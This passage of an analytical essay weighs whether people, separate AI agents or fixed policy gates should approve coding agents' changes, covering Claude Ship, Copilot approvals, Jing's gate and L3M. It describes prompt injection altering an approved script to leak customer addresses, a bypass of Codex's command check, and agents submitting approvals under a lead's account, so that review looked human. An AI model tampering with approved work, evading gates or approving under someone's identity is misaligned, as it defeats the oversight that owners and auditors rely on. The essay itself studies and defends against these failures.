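In a public reply, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and none involved code written by AI. Amazon also told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

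The reports are based on internal documents that journalists saw, while the denial rests on Amazon's word. Roytburg complicates the denial by noting that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one no longer named AI-assisted changes as a factor. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments that affect the most critical parts of the shopping site. Both sides could be partly right if Treadwell proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, or if the extra checks apply to critical systems whether or not an engineer used AI. Either way, the case is not good evidence that a large company tried doing without human approval and then restored it.

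Amazon has confirmed a different measure at AWS, its cloud computing division. The Stack reported that AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a disruption to one of its services in December. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed the disruption on an engineer's overly broad permissions. The review covers access to live systems rather than each change. Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the review applies to an agent's access.

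According to Amazon's account of the retail incident, an AI tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. Analysis and authority were already separate, since the tool only gave advice and a person took the action. The separation did not help because the engineer apparently did not know the advice was wrong. A more senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, which supports choosing an approver with the right knowledge. A rule that merely requires a person to approve does not guarantee that knowledge. Amazon also said that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, which another approval would not have fixed.

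### Approval without review

The main objection to requiring a person's approval is that a merge gate cannot ensure the person reviewed the change. The repository records the same approval whether someone studied the change for an hour or never opened it. Agents can also produce changes much faster than people can read them, so people may stop reviewing carefully as the number of changes grows.

Requiring a person's approval has some effect even when the approver doesn't examine the change. It stops an agent from merging a change when no approver is available, and it records who approved it. But if the approver accepts everything, the requirement only delays a bad change until that person is next available. The record may even mislead, because it suggests that someone examined the change.

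Patel's advice shows how hard this is to avoid. Patel wants reviewers to examine an agent's reasoning, but also recommends single-click approval so that people do not become a bottleneck. Single-click approval is harmless if the approver has already read the change, but it also makes it easier to approve without reading. An auditor could not tell from the log alone whether the approver had read the change.

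Supporters can reply that a team could require human approval only for sensitive paths, using GitHub's rule for named teams and files. The shop might list its payment and login code, its workflow files, the instructions it gives its agents and the merge gate's settings. Approvers would then see fewer requests and have more time for each. Patel's focus on risky actions and Amazon's reported plan for "controlled friction" follow the same reasoning.

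A file's location, however, is only a rough guide to the harm a change could do. The shop's payment page might use postcode code from a folder of general-purpose tools, outside the listed paths, to check a customer's address with the bank. A mistake in that code could cause the bank to refuse valid payments even if nobody had changed the payment folder. An attacker who knew the list could look for unlisted code that affects payments. The team would have to revise the list as the program changed, and require human approval for changes to the list.

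Limiting the rule also affects which standards a team can meet. NIST's dual-authorisation addition allows a limited rule, because the organisation selects the components that need two people. SLSA's Level 4 does not, because it covers every change to a protected branch unless the organisation uses the exception for trusted robots. A team that requires human approval only for sensitive paths no longer follows the strict form of the view, and it still has to decide who or what will approve everything else.

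## The view that a separate AI agent may approve routine changes

If people approve only the sensitive changes, something else has to approve the routine ones. Supporters of AI approval would give that job to an agent other than the one that wrote the change. That agent's approval would count at the merge gate, so a routine change could reach main without any person reading it.

### The case for an AI approver

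The argument starts with the number of changes to review. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main repository in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to the Japanese technology site @IT, which summarised a post Anthropic published on 15 October. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or a working day for more than 300 people.

Most companies merge far fewer changes, but smaller teams report growth too. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, by the monitoring-tool company Honeycomb, reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code.

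Supporters add that most changes carry little risk, so a team wastes attention by spreading it evenly. Suppose the shop's engineers have five hours a day to review the 100 changes its agents propose. Each change gets three minutes if people must approve them all, but the 20 riskiest get 15 minutes each if an AI approver handles the rest.

This works only if the team can tell which changes are risky. A dangerous change that ends up among the 80 now gets no human attention. A reviewer with three minutes may notice that a spelling correction also edits the login page, though supporters would say that such a hurried reviewer rarely catches a subtle fault.

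The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A one-line configuration edit can expose a private database to the internet. Yet *Auto-approval*, from the documentation of the smaller review product cubic, lists "small config edits" among the changes that may not need a human reviewer, along with documentation updates and test-only changes.

Some evidence also suggests that automated checks can do better than people at repetitive approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands in the company's tests than manual review did. But Anthropic sells the product it tested, and deciding whether an agent may run a command is different from deciding whether a change should become part of a program.

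### Monperrus's argument

The fullest defence of this view is *The End of Code Review* (2026), in which Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. The paper draws on earlier studies and contains no new experiment.

Monperrus begins by saying that code review is meant to find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its program is changing. Human reviewers are not very good at finding defects. Research at Microsoft found that they seldom catch deep errors of logic and that their comments mostly concern style, small improvements and questions about intent. Review also takes a lot of time. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and whoever submits a change often waits more than a day for a response.

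He then argues that agents can serve each purpose at least as well. A person often reads only the lines that changed, but an agent can also read the surrounding files, the tests and the history of each function. It can fix a fault and rerun the tests, apply a team's conventions, and write an explanation of the change for everyone else.

Monperrus then argues that the arrangement most companies have adopted, in which agents write the code and people must approve it, is a dead end. Code from a model tends to look plausible even when it is wrong, so reviewers approve it because it reads well and the tests pass. The queue also grows as agents produce more code, so reviewers have less time for each change. The review becomes a formality, and the company still loses the speed it hoped to gain from agents.

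Finally, Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth. As agents find more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before. He would have the merge gate accept an agent's sign-off, backed by test results, security scans and a record of the agent's reasoning. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

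His evidence does not fully support his conclusion. He relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The best agents' success rate on it rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench tests whether an agent can write a fix that passes the project's tests, while an approver needs a different skill, noticing problems that the tests miss.

He also cites studies in which AI reviewers' comments were about as good as those of trained people. If people rarely find deep errors, that is a low standard. Matching it could justify replacing people with agents to save money, but would not show that agents catch what people miss. These studies are also from 2022 and 2023, and today's agents may do much better. His source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code is a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents.

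Monperrus describes agent reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's experience contradicts both claims. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review product, gives an average of 20 minutes and $15–25 per review. Twenty minutes is still much faster than waiting a day for a colleague. Determinism matters more for an approver. @IT reports that one internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction in a night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer repeatedly flagged had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. An approver that accepted a change after one clean review could have missed the same kind of bug.

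The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%. That saved time, but it is unclear from this figure alone whether the first review became more thorough or the later ones less demanding.

Monperrus answers several objections. An agent may approve a change when it should have admitted doubt, so he would require several agents to agree and would train them to say when they do not know. He accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and suggests specialised security models as reviewers. Another objection is that automated approval leaves nobody accountable. He replies that ethical questions belong in planning the software and monitoring it after release, with a person brought in for doubtful cases.

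He has no comparable answer to prompt injection. He concedes that nobody has fully solved it and that it gives attackers a method they could not use against a human reviewer. Limiting agents to approving routine changes helps only if the attacker cannot make a harmful change look routine.

### Copilot's approvals

GitHub has offered a limited form of AI approval since 1 September 2026. Copilot could already review pull requests, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes two additions. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which is only a recommendation and doesn't affect whether the pull request can be merged. If an administrator allows it, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the repository's required approvals.

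Approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels:

- For an enterprise, which may contain many organisations, administrators can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide.
- For an organisation, they can turn approvals on or off for every repository, turn them on for selected ones, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators.
- For a repository, they can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

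If someone pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. Someone can then ask Copilot for a new review.

Turning the feature on can reduce the number of people who approve a change without changing how many approvals are required. If a repository requires two approvals, one could come from Copilot and the other from a person. The shop's repository requires only one, so Copilot's approval could be enough. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, warns that simply counting approvals does not preserve separation of duties, because GitHub can count a bot's review. It recommends requiring a review from code owners.

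The path limits let a team, for example, confine Copilot to documentation and keep it away from workflow files. But they have the same weakness as path lists for human approval, because a file's location is only a rough guide to its risk.

### Claude Ship

Anthropic took longer to let its review product approve anything. It introduced Code Review in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said that code per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Several agents examined each pull request and posted comments, but people still approved or rejected it, as The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces AI-Powered Code Review to Ease Developer Workloads* reported. The product was designed to always return a neutral result at the merge gate, so it could neither approve nor block a pull request.

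The Hans India also reported Anthropic's figure that engineers considered fewer than 1% of the findings incorrect. This suggests the product raised few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the product missed, which matters more once an agent can approve changes.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents, PR Steward and Claude Approvals, both in beta. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes how they divide the work. Code Review looks for problems, and PR Steward fixes them, along with failing tests and merge conflicts. After each push, PR Steward comments on what it changed and how to undo it, but it is not allowed to approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals decides whether a change meets the team's approval policy.

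PR Steward does the job of the shop's fixing agent, Code Review that of its review agent, and Claude Approvals that of its approver. The product therefore separates the power to edit a pull request from the power to approve it. All three agents come from one company, and it is unclear how likely they are to make the same mistakes.

The approval policy is a file on the repository's default branch, usually main. A team writes it in plain language and can base its rules on Code Review's findings or on classifiers (here, descriptions that a model uses to sort changes into categories). Anyone who can edit this file can change what the agent approves.

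A plain-language policy can cover cases that a list of file paths would miss. The shop might require a person to approve anything that affects payments. A model that found that the payment page used the postcode code could then apply the rule, even though the file was in a general-purpose folder. But another model, or the same one on another day, might classify a two-line fix to an address field as unrelated to payments, whereas a path limit would treat the file the same way every time.

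Claude Approvals approves a change, but GitHub merges it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that a pull request can be merged without a person touching it. The team has to write a policy that permits this and turn on auto-merge, a GitHub setting that merges a pull request once it meets every condition of the gate. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* reports that teams can also decide whether a change's author counts toward the human approvals their policy requires. If the author counts, the author alone might satisfy a policy that requires one person.

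Anthropic advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would decide but doesn't approve anything. The team can compare these decisions with its own reviewers' decisions before letting the agent's approval count. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* also quotes the company's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

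Observe-only mode is good for finding obvious disagreements, such as when an agent would approve changes the team always discusses. It is less useful for finding rare dangers. If one change in 1,000 were harmful, a team that watched 300 typical changes would have about a 74% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a flaw that both the agent and the human reviewer missed, because they would appear to agree.

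### How the Claude Code team sorts changes

The Claude Code team had adopted a similar process before the launch. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, according to @IT, and the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request and how long it waits for them. It also watches for a rise in incidents or in reverts, which undo merged changes.

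A classifier reads each change and assigns it to a risk tier, which determines how many people must approve it:

| Risk tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features only for employees, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews and checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
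| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. The system prompt is the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model.

A second classifier can call for another person's review when the tier does not require one. It can only add human review, so its mistakes may waste an engineer's time but cannot remove an approval that the tier requires. Some parts of the code always need human review, whatever the classifiers output.

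When the first classifier rates a change as low risk, the change no longer needs human approval and can merge if it passes the remaining checks. The classifier therefore shares in the authority to approve changes, even though it only sorts them. Merging without human approval also falls short of SLSA's Level 4, unless the organisation uses the exception for trusted robots.

In July, the team told Willison that people still reviewed critical changes by hand, while it increasingly relied on automated review for the product's "outer layers". The two can be hard to separate. The automatic updater, for example, installs new code on users' machines, so a bad change could do widespread harm, but the team places it in the medium tier, where one approval is enough.

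### A documentation fix and a high-risk change

Help Net Security follows one real correction through Claude Ship. A page of Anthropic's documentation implied that a certain key could retrieve usage data for two of its subscription plans, and a customer had misunderstood it. A product manager asked Claude Tag, an agent that works in the team's chat, whether anyone was already fixing the page. Claude Tag opened a pull request. Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening.

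Under the team's tiers, a documentation change needs no human approval. This one began with a product manager's question, and a documentation reviewer still signed off on it. It shows how quickly a small correction can be merged, but if the reviewer was a person, it is not an example of merging without human review.

A high-risk change takes longer. In an invented example, an engineer asks Claude to alter the code that decides which commands Claude Code may run without its user's permission. Claude writes the change and runs the tests, and another agent reviews the edits without seeing the conversation that produced them. Once the pull request is open, several agents search it for bugs. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings with enough votes. A separate automated review looks for security problems. Any open finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it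 or closes the discussion with a reason.

If the classifier places the change in the high tier, two people must then approve it. A merge queue repeats the checks against the latest version of the main branch, in case another change has created a conflict. The new behaviour normally reaches Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, and then the public in two stages. The author and an engineer on duty watch for problems and can turn the flag off.

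The classifier might also get this wrong, because the new code sits behind a flag and the team gives additions behind a flag as an example of low risk. If the classifier gave more weight to the flag than to what the code does, neither of the two people would have to see the change. The second classifier might still require a person's review, or the file might be one that always needs human approval. Otherwise, the change could merge on automated checks alone.

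The team also has no circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically tighten approvals when reverts or incidents increase. @IT reports that the engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

### Merges and reverts

Anthropic's main evidence that the process works is that the Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked them. They also cover the Claude Code team, not the main repository, which gets 30,000 changes a day.

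The fall in the reverted share is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If the number of pull requests doubled and the reverted share fell by 40%, total reverts would rise by 20%. The share could also fall because agents were making more small, safe changes, even if the risky ones were no safer. In the announcement that ITPro quotes, Anthropic describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", so the fall can't be attributed to the AI reviewer alone.

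Honeycomb had a less favourable result by a different measure. Its incidents grew roughly in line with its merges, so each change was about as likely to cause an incident as before. The company now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of keeping the number of incidents steady.

A revert also requires someone to notice a problem and decide to undo the change. If the shop's checkout page breaks, customers complain within minutes. But if a change removes a check that stops one customer from seeing another's orders, the page still works normally for honest customers. The flaw might remain for years, and the change that introduced it would count as a success. An attacker who introduced a flaw on purpose would try to keep it unnoticed in this way.

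Even faults that the team notices may not appear in the figure, because engineers can turn off a flag or write another fix instead of reverting. Changes merged in late September also had only a few weeks to go wrong before Anthropic published its post in mid-October.

The same gap affects how the team tests its AI reviewer. Engineers collected pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting, identified the bug in each, and now run the reviewer on this collection every day. The reviewer can improve at catching faults like those the team has already found, but the collection leaves out flaws that nobody noticed. To estimate how many security flaws get through, the team could plant known ones in test pull requests and count how many the process would approve.

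## The view that fixed rules outside the model should decide

A team that uses Claude Approvals writes its own approval policy, but a model interprets that policy for every change, and hostile text in a pull request might influence the interpretation. Supporters of fixed rules therefore want the last check before an action to be a policy gate, a program outside the model that allows or refuses the action using rules no agent in the pipeline can alter.

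A person or an AI agent may still judge the change. The shop's merge service already works this way, merging a change only if the tests pass and an identity on the list has approved it. Supporters object only when the final safeguard is a model following an instruction.

### Instructions and enforcement

A prompt can tell a model to get approval before doing anything dangerous, but the model may not comply. Jing writes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on such prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper accepts that these instructions help guide a model towards suitable plans, but recommends a hard mechanism wherever one can enforce the same policy.

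Jing tested this by giving Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed actions five times, and 2,164 of the 2,250 calls produced a usable decision. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they would be with a person present. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would grant its own request. A model that followed its instruction by asking for approval before a dangerous deletion therefore still added to the 78.1%. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, but because it never refused outright, it was counted as permitting 100% of the dangerous operations.

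The models' inconsistency doesn't depend on that assumption. Even at the setting meant to make their output most repeatable, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. A fixed gate always gives the same verdict for the same action and rules, which makes it much easier to test.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared gates with defences that rely on a model. Two small open models given hostile text proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks. The strictest gate, which limited the agent to what the user's task required, let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. But a defence that marked untrusted text and added an AI detector reduced the rate at which the models proposed the attacker's action to 12% and 0%, so it did better than the gate with the second, larger model.

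The attacks in that test were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated an attacker who kept adapting, and every model-based defence eventually failed. But they had assumed that such defences weaken with repeated attempts, and the larger model's results contradicted this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a gate always stops more attacks. A gate's main advantage is that hostile text can change what the model proposes but not the rules used to judge it.

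### Jing's four roles

Jing's design puts four roles between an agent and the operating system: a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor.

The planner drafts an action, preferably as a typed request, which is a form with fixed fields such as an operation from a closed list, the full path of a file and any arguments. The system also accepts ordinary shell commands, but these are harder to check because the gate has to work out what each command would do, and there are many ways to write the same deletion.

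The policy gate compares the request with a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An allowed action goes ahead automatically. "Ask" means a person must approve the action on the spot, and if nobody answers in time, the system treats it as refused. A denied action stops unless someone explicitly overrides the decision.

The executor has the privileges to carry out the action, but first checks the approval again. Each step adds an entry to a ledger, which the auditor reviews on a schedule for unresolved items. The auditor doesn't decide whether an action goes ahead. The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules or the ledger.

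A gate can be very simple. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate is a function that takes a tool's name, its arguments and the current state of a database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It doesn't call a model and cannot write anything. If the gate crashes, the action goes ahead, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. That would be a poor choice for a merge gate, because an attacker who could crash it could merge anything. Jing's system is meant to refuse when something breaks, and did so in 87.5% of tests with deliberately broken parts.

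### A script that changes after approval

Suppose the shop has fixed its checkout page and now wants to remove stray spaces from the postcodes in old customer records. The fixing agent writes a script and asks to run it. The gate's rules require a person's approval for any script that edits customer records, so the gate returns "ask". It also computes the script's digest, which begins with 7c1e, and records it with the request. An engineer reads the script and approves it.

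Before the script runs, the agent reads a new bug report containing a prompt injection and adds a line to the script that copies customers' addresses to a public folder. The request still names the same operation and file, so checking the request alone would not reveal the change. But the executor recomputes the digest from the file's current bytes. The digest now begins with b905, so the executor refuses to run the script. The agent has to submit the new version for approval before it can run, and the engineer can then see the added line.

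If the agent instead restores the original script, the digests match and the executor runs it once. The executor then marks the approval as used, so the agent cannot run the script again a month later, when the records might have a different format. Jing made the executor record this itself because a separate program might fail to, leaving the approval reusable.

Jing tried seven versions of this attack on a decoy file. Two deleted it before the system checked the file's contents, and none ran afterwards. In the wider benchmark, the executor's check raised the share of attacks on approvals that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. *ZeroGate* (2026) is similarly strict about content. Its signed pass permits one write of one exact action, and the agent may need a new pass if the file changes, even by shrinking.

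### Jing's evaluation

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 tests with broken parts. Jing compared eight versions of the system that added protections step by step. The table gives the results for five. Attack success covers the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks refused |
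|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| With a check of the file's digest before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| With a sandbox as well | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change, whatever command the program uses. The sandbox alone accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, and Jing warns against crediting the four roles for it.

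A check on requests can fail if an agent can get the same result by a route the check doesn't cover, whereas a sandbox limits what every route can reach. Chen and colleagues found a way around Codex's check on certain commands. The assistant could then delete files inside the working folder without a reviewer, but the sandbox still stopped it from deleting files outside that folder on its own.

The sandbox also blocked six of the 54 harmless tasks, while the policy gate blocked none. Jing says this happened because the gate permitted work in some folders that the sandbox didn't let the agent change. A team could avoid some of these refusals by setting the gate and the sandbox to allow changes in the same folders.

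The 7.7% figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. None of these was among the five the model had predicted, so the close match between the percentages is partly luck. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence. Jing tried 88 attacks both with and without the real sandbox, and 45 of them ran only when it was off.

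The gate also permitted many openly dangerous operations. The full system with its sandbox had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, compared with 78.1% for the models that had only an instruction. The two rates come from different sets of cases, and both count a request for a person's approval as permission. The gate made no model calls, so it was also cheaper than the three models, which cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

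Jing is the paper's only author and built both the system and its tests. The paper is a preprint submitted to the IEEE, and all the experiments ran on one Windows computer. Jing excluded colluding agents, so the results don't show how the design would perform if a hijacked reviewer helped a hijacked author.

The tests showed a risk for pipelines with many agents, because the ledger lost records when programs wrote to it at the same time. It lost 9.66% of them with two programs and 31.32% with eight, until Jing added a lock. The tests also uncovered four faults that design reviews had missed. One of them made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, and this failure made the system appear stricter.

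### Enforcing a person's approval at the moment of merging

A person may approve a merge long before it happens, and a separate program may carry it out. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that before agents, the person who approved a merge typically also held the login that authorised it. Now an agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can merge without waiting for the review. A log doesn't prevent this, because nothing forces the agent to consult it, and an entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version she approved or under which policy.

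In their design, only a program called the commit adapter holds the merge credential. Their main example is an agent's pull request that changes source code, tests and deployment settings. A reviewer examines the change, the test results and the repository's policies. The system saves this evidence and the decision in a ledger that programs can add to but not rewrite. The adapter merges the change only if four conditions hold:

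- The workflow actually passed through the approval step required for the route it took. The model never supplies the record of that route.
- The decision used the policy version and the ledger state that the system fixed when the workflow began.
- The change has the same digest as the approved version. If the reviewer edited it, the record includes digests of the original, the edit and the result.
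- If the workflow reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it met the conditions for doing so.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge, so an attacker who controls the agent can prevent a merge but cannot forge an approval. This protection depends on the adapter having the only usable credential, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure that. They note that coding assistants typically run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials.

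The adapter makes the same checks whether the decision came from a person, an earlier decision or an automatic rule. An AI approver could probably make the decision too, though the paper did not test one.

None of their evidence comes from live use. A checker for the first condition made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflow plans, some of which had missing or misplaced approvals. They also replayed 33,056 pull requests written by agents. Reusing decisions on identical cases would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. Adding a rule that let documentation changes through would have raised this to 8.5%, and the outcome would have differed from the recorded human decision in about 1% of the skipped reviews.

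A similar rule for translated articles worked badly. It skipped human review of short passages that seemed low-risk and passed some automatic checks, but about 63% of the outcomes it added differed from human reviewers' decisions. The researchers could use the ledger to trace the disagreements to that rule, but it could not have shown them beforehand that the rule was too broad.

### Writing, approving and running in L3M

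L3M, the system built at Amazon, applies separation of duties to building and running programs as well as approving them. Eisenach and colleagues divide the work so that no party can both write a set of bytes and run them, and a gate between writing and running approves the exact bytes.

Their simplest example is a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program. An agent may edit the Makefile, but only a person can "bless" it, using a command that agents cannot run. The blessing is a digest of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. If any of these changes, the blessing no longer applies. An agent can start a blessed build, but cannot pass it arguments that would change what it does.

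A larger build can use two agents. The builder writes and compiles the source code but cannot run the finished program. The runner can run the program but cannot change it, and can write only to a new output folder. If hostile text hijacks the builder, the program still won't run until another party hands it to the runner. The builder needs its own sandbox because compiling a program can execute code.

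An agent also cannot increase its own authority. It can create other agents and give them permissions, but only within the limits of its own, and the system refuses requests for more. The original permissions come from a person. L3M always enforces these limits and reserves blessing for people, but it does not require separate builder and runner agents. L3M would also let someone give a single agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, which could let it leak the code.

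Eisenach and colleagues measured how much such restrictions reduce performance by running Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Code solved 59.5% with all its permission checks turned off. L3M solved 41.7% with an unreviewed shell, and 27.0% when the agent had only tools whose effects the system could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code did better partly because nobody had tuned L3M for efficiency, so the fall from 41.7% to 27.0% is a better guide to the effect of restricting the tools.

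L3M can also keep the shell and have a second model, which has no tools, review each command. The review made no clear difference to the success rate but increased model calls by about 85%. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands, and in normal use only those would go to a person.

### Can a fixed rule tell whether a change is good?

A merge gate can check that the postcode fix has passed its tests and been approved, but not that the fix is good. Eisenach and colleagues concede that their theorems cover what an action can do, and that "nothing says a patch is correct".

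*AgentTrust* (2026) started with 170 rules and added more with the test categories in mind. The new rules helped with threats that contain a recognisable piece of text, but made no difference when a harmless action and a harmful one differed only in their destination, scope or content. For example, two pull requests in the shop's repository might edit the same login file and pass the same tests, even though one of them removes a check on who is logged in. A rule based only on the file's name and the test results would treat them identically.

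Aljumaily and colleagues found the same limit. Their strictest gate still let through harm done within permitted actions, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. In their simulation, a fully hijacked model still succeeded in 23.1% of attacks, with an average harm of only 0.69 out of 10. But they rated harm by the tool used, so writing a file always scored 3, however false its contents. That low average wouldn't apply to merging, where the same permitted action could correct a typo or install a back door.

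Supporters can reply that the gate only needs to enforce a decision that someone else makes. An engineer can judge the login change while the gate checks that the approval came from that engineer and covers this exact version. This check is valuable, but if the engineer is careless or deceived, the gate will enforce a bad decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a valid record doesn't show that the reviewer or the policy was right, and *ZeroGate* makes the same point about its signatures. For most code changes, then, fixed rules work better for enforcing a person's or an agent's decision than for replacing it.

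Rules can also require evidence besides an approval. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a fixed policy that decides using facts signed by trusted sources. Anyone with the recorded inputs can repeat the decision. The shop could require a signed result from a testing service that its agents do not control. That would stop an agent from inventing a test result, though a harmful change might still pass the tests.

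A model can add judgement without the power to override the rules. In *Sapien* (2026), a fixed policy lets an agent read one file and send a single email to Alice, while a model checks whether the email accurately summarises the file. If hostile text causes the model to wrongly approve the email, the agent can still send only that one email to Alice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends the same arrangement, in which a model advises on questions of meaning but cannot approve anything that a fixed check rejects.

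Fixed rules protect less at a merge gate, because permission to "merge a change that passes the tests" covers a huge range of possible changes, while permission to "send one email to Alice" is narrow. The shop could therefore let an AI reviewer block a change but never let the reviewer's approval replace the required one.

Fixed rules also make the pipeline depend on whoever writes them. *NOMOS* (2026) argues that handwritten gates move the bottleneck from the model to the policy engineer, and that a gate without judgement will enforce any mistakes in the policy exactly as written. How carefully the rules are written affects how many attacks get through. Of 33 attack variants that Aljumaily and colleagues tried, a gate with simple checks on each tool's arguments would have admitted 18, a more careful version six, and their strictest gate one. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore recommends testing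 the rules themselves, including with scenarios written by someone independent.

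## Whether the approver is a different party from the author

An approval adds protection only if the author of the change does not control it. A merge gate tests for this by comparing the account that opened a pull request with the account that approved it. The comparison works well when each account represents a different person. It can fail when one person can use two accounts, or when a person and an agent share one.

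Developers could bypass required review before coding agents existed. GitHub Actions, which runs a repository's automated jobs, has its own identity, and a job could use it to approve pull requests. A developer could therefore propose a change and have a job supply the required approval, and the change would merge without anyone else reviewing it. In January 2022 GitHub gave administrators a setting that stops such approvals from counting, but still counted them by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

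Even with jobs blocked from approving pull requests, a developer could have a job open one and then approve it personally. That May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to stop jobs from opening pull requests. According to GitHub's current documentation, jobs in new organisations can neither open nor approve pull requests by default.

### Agents acting under people's names

A coding agent can act through a person's account, the reverse of the 2022 case, in which a person acted through an automated identity. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of this at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead and works with two software engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to use approvals by someone other than the author of a change as evidence that it controlled its changes.

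All the agents were Claude Code sessions. Manji ran many at once and gave them different roles. One wrote instructions for the others and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and the rest each worked on a feature or a data task. Despite their separate roles, Manji's sessions all used Manji's GitHub account, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change branch protection. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

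The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Only 229 had an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as a co-author. He inferred the other 428 because they came from his own account, where agent sessions did nearly all the work. Session transcripts support this inference, showing that a session opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests they cover.

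From 3 October, GitHub required every merge into main to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Over the next two weeks the team merged 263 changes into main, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all of them met both conditions. For 192 of them, the approval came from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had approval only from Manji's account, and an agent session submitted every one of those approvals.

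In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried an agent's marker. An agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but on GitHub it looked as though the technical lead had approved an engineer's work.

### What the 71 approvals leave unknown

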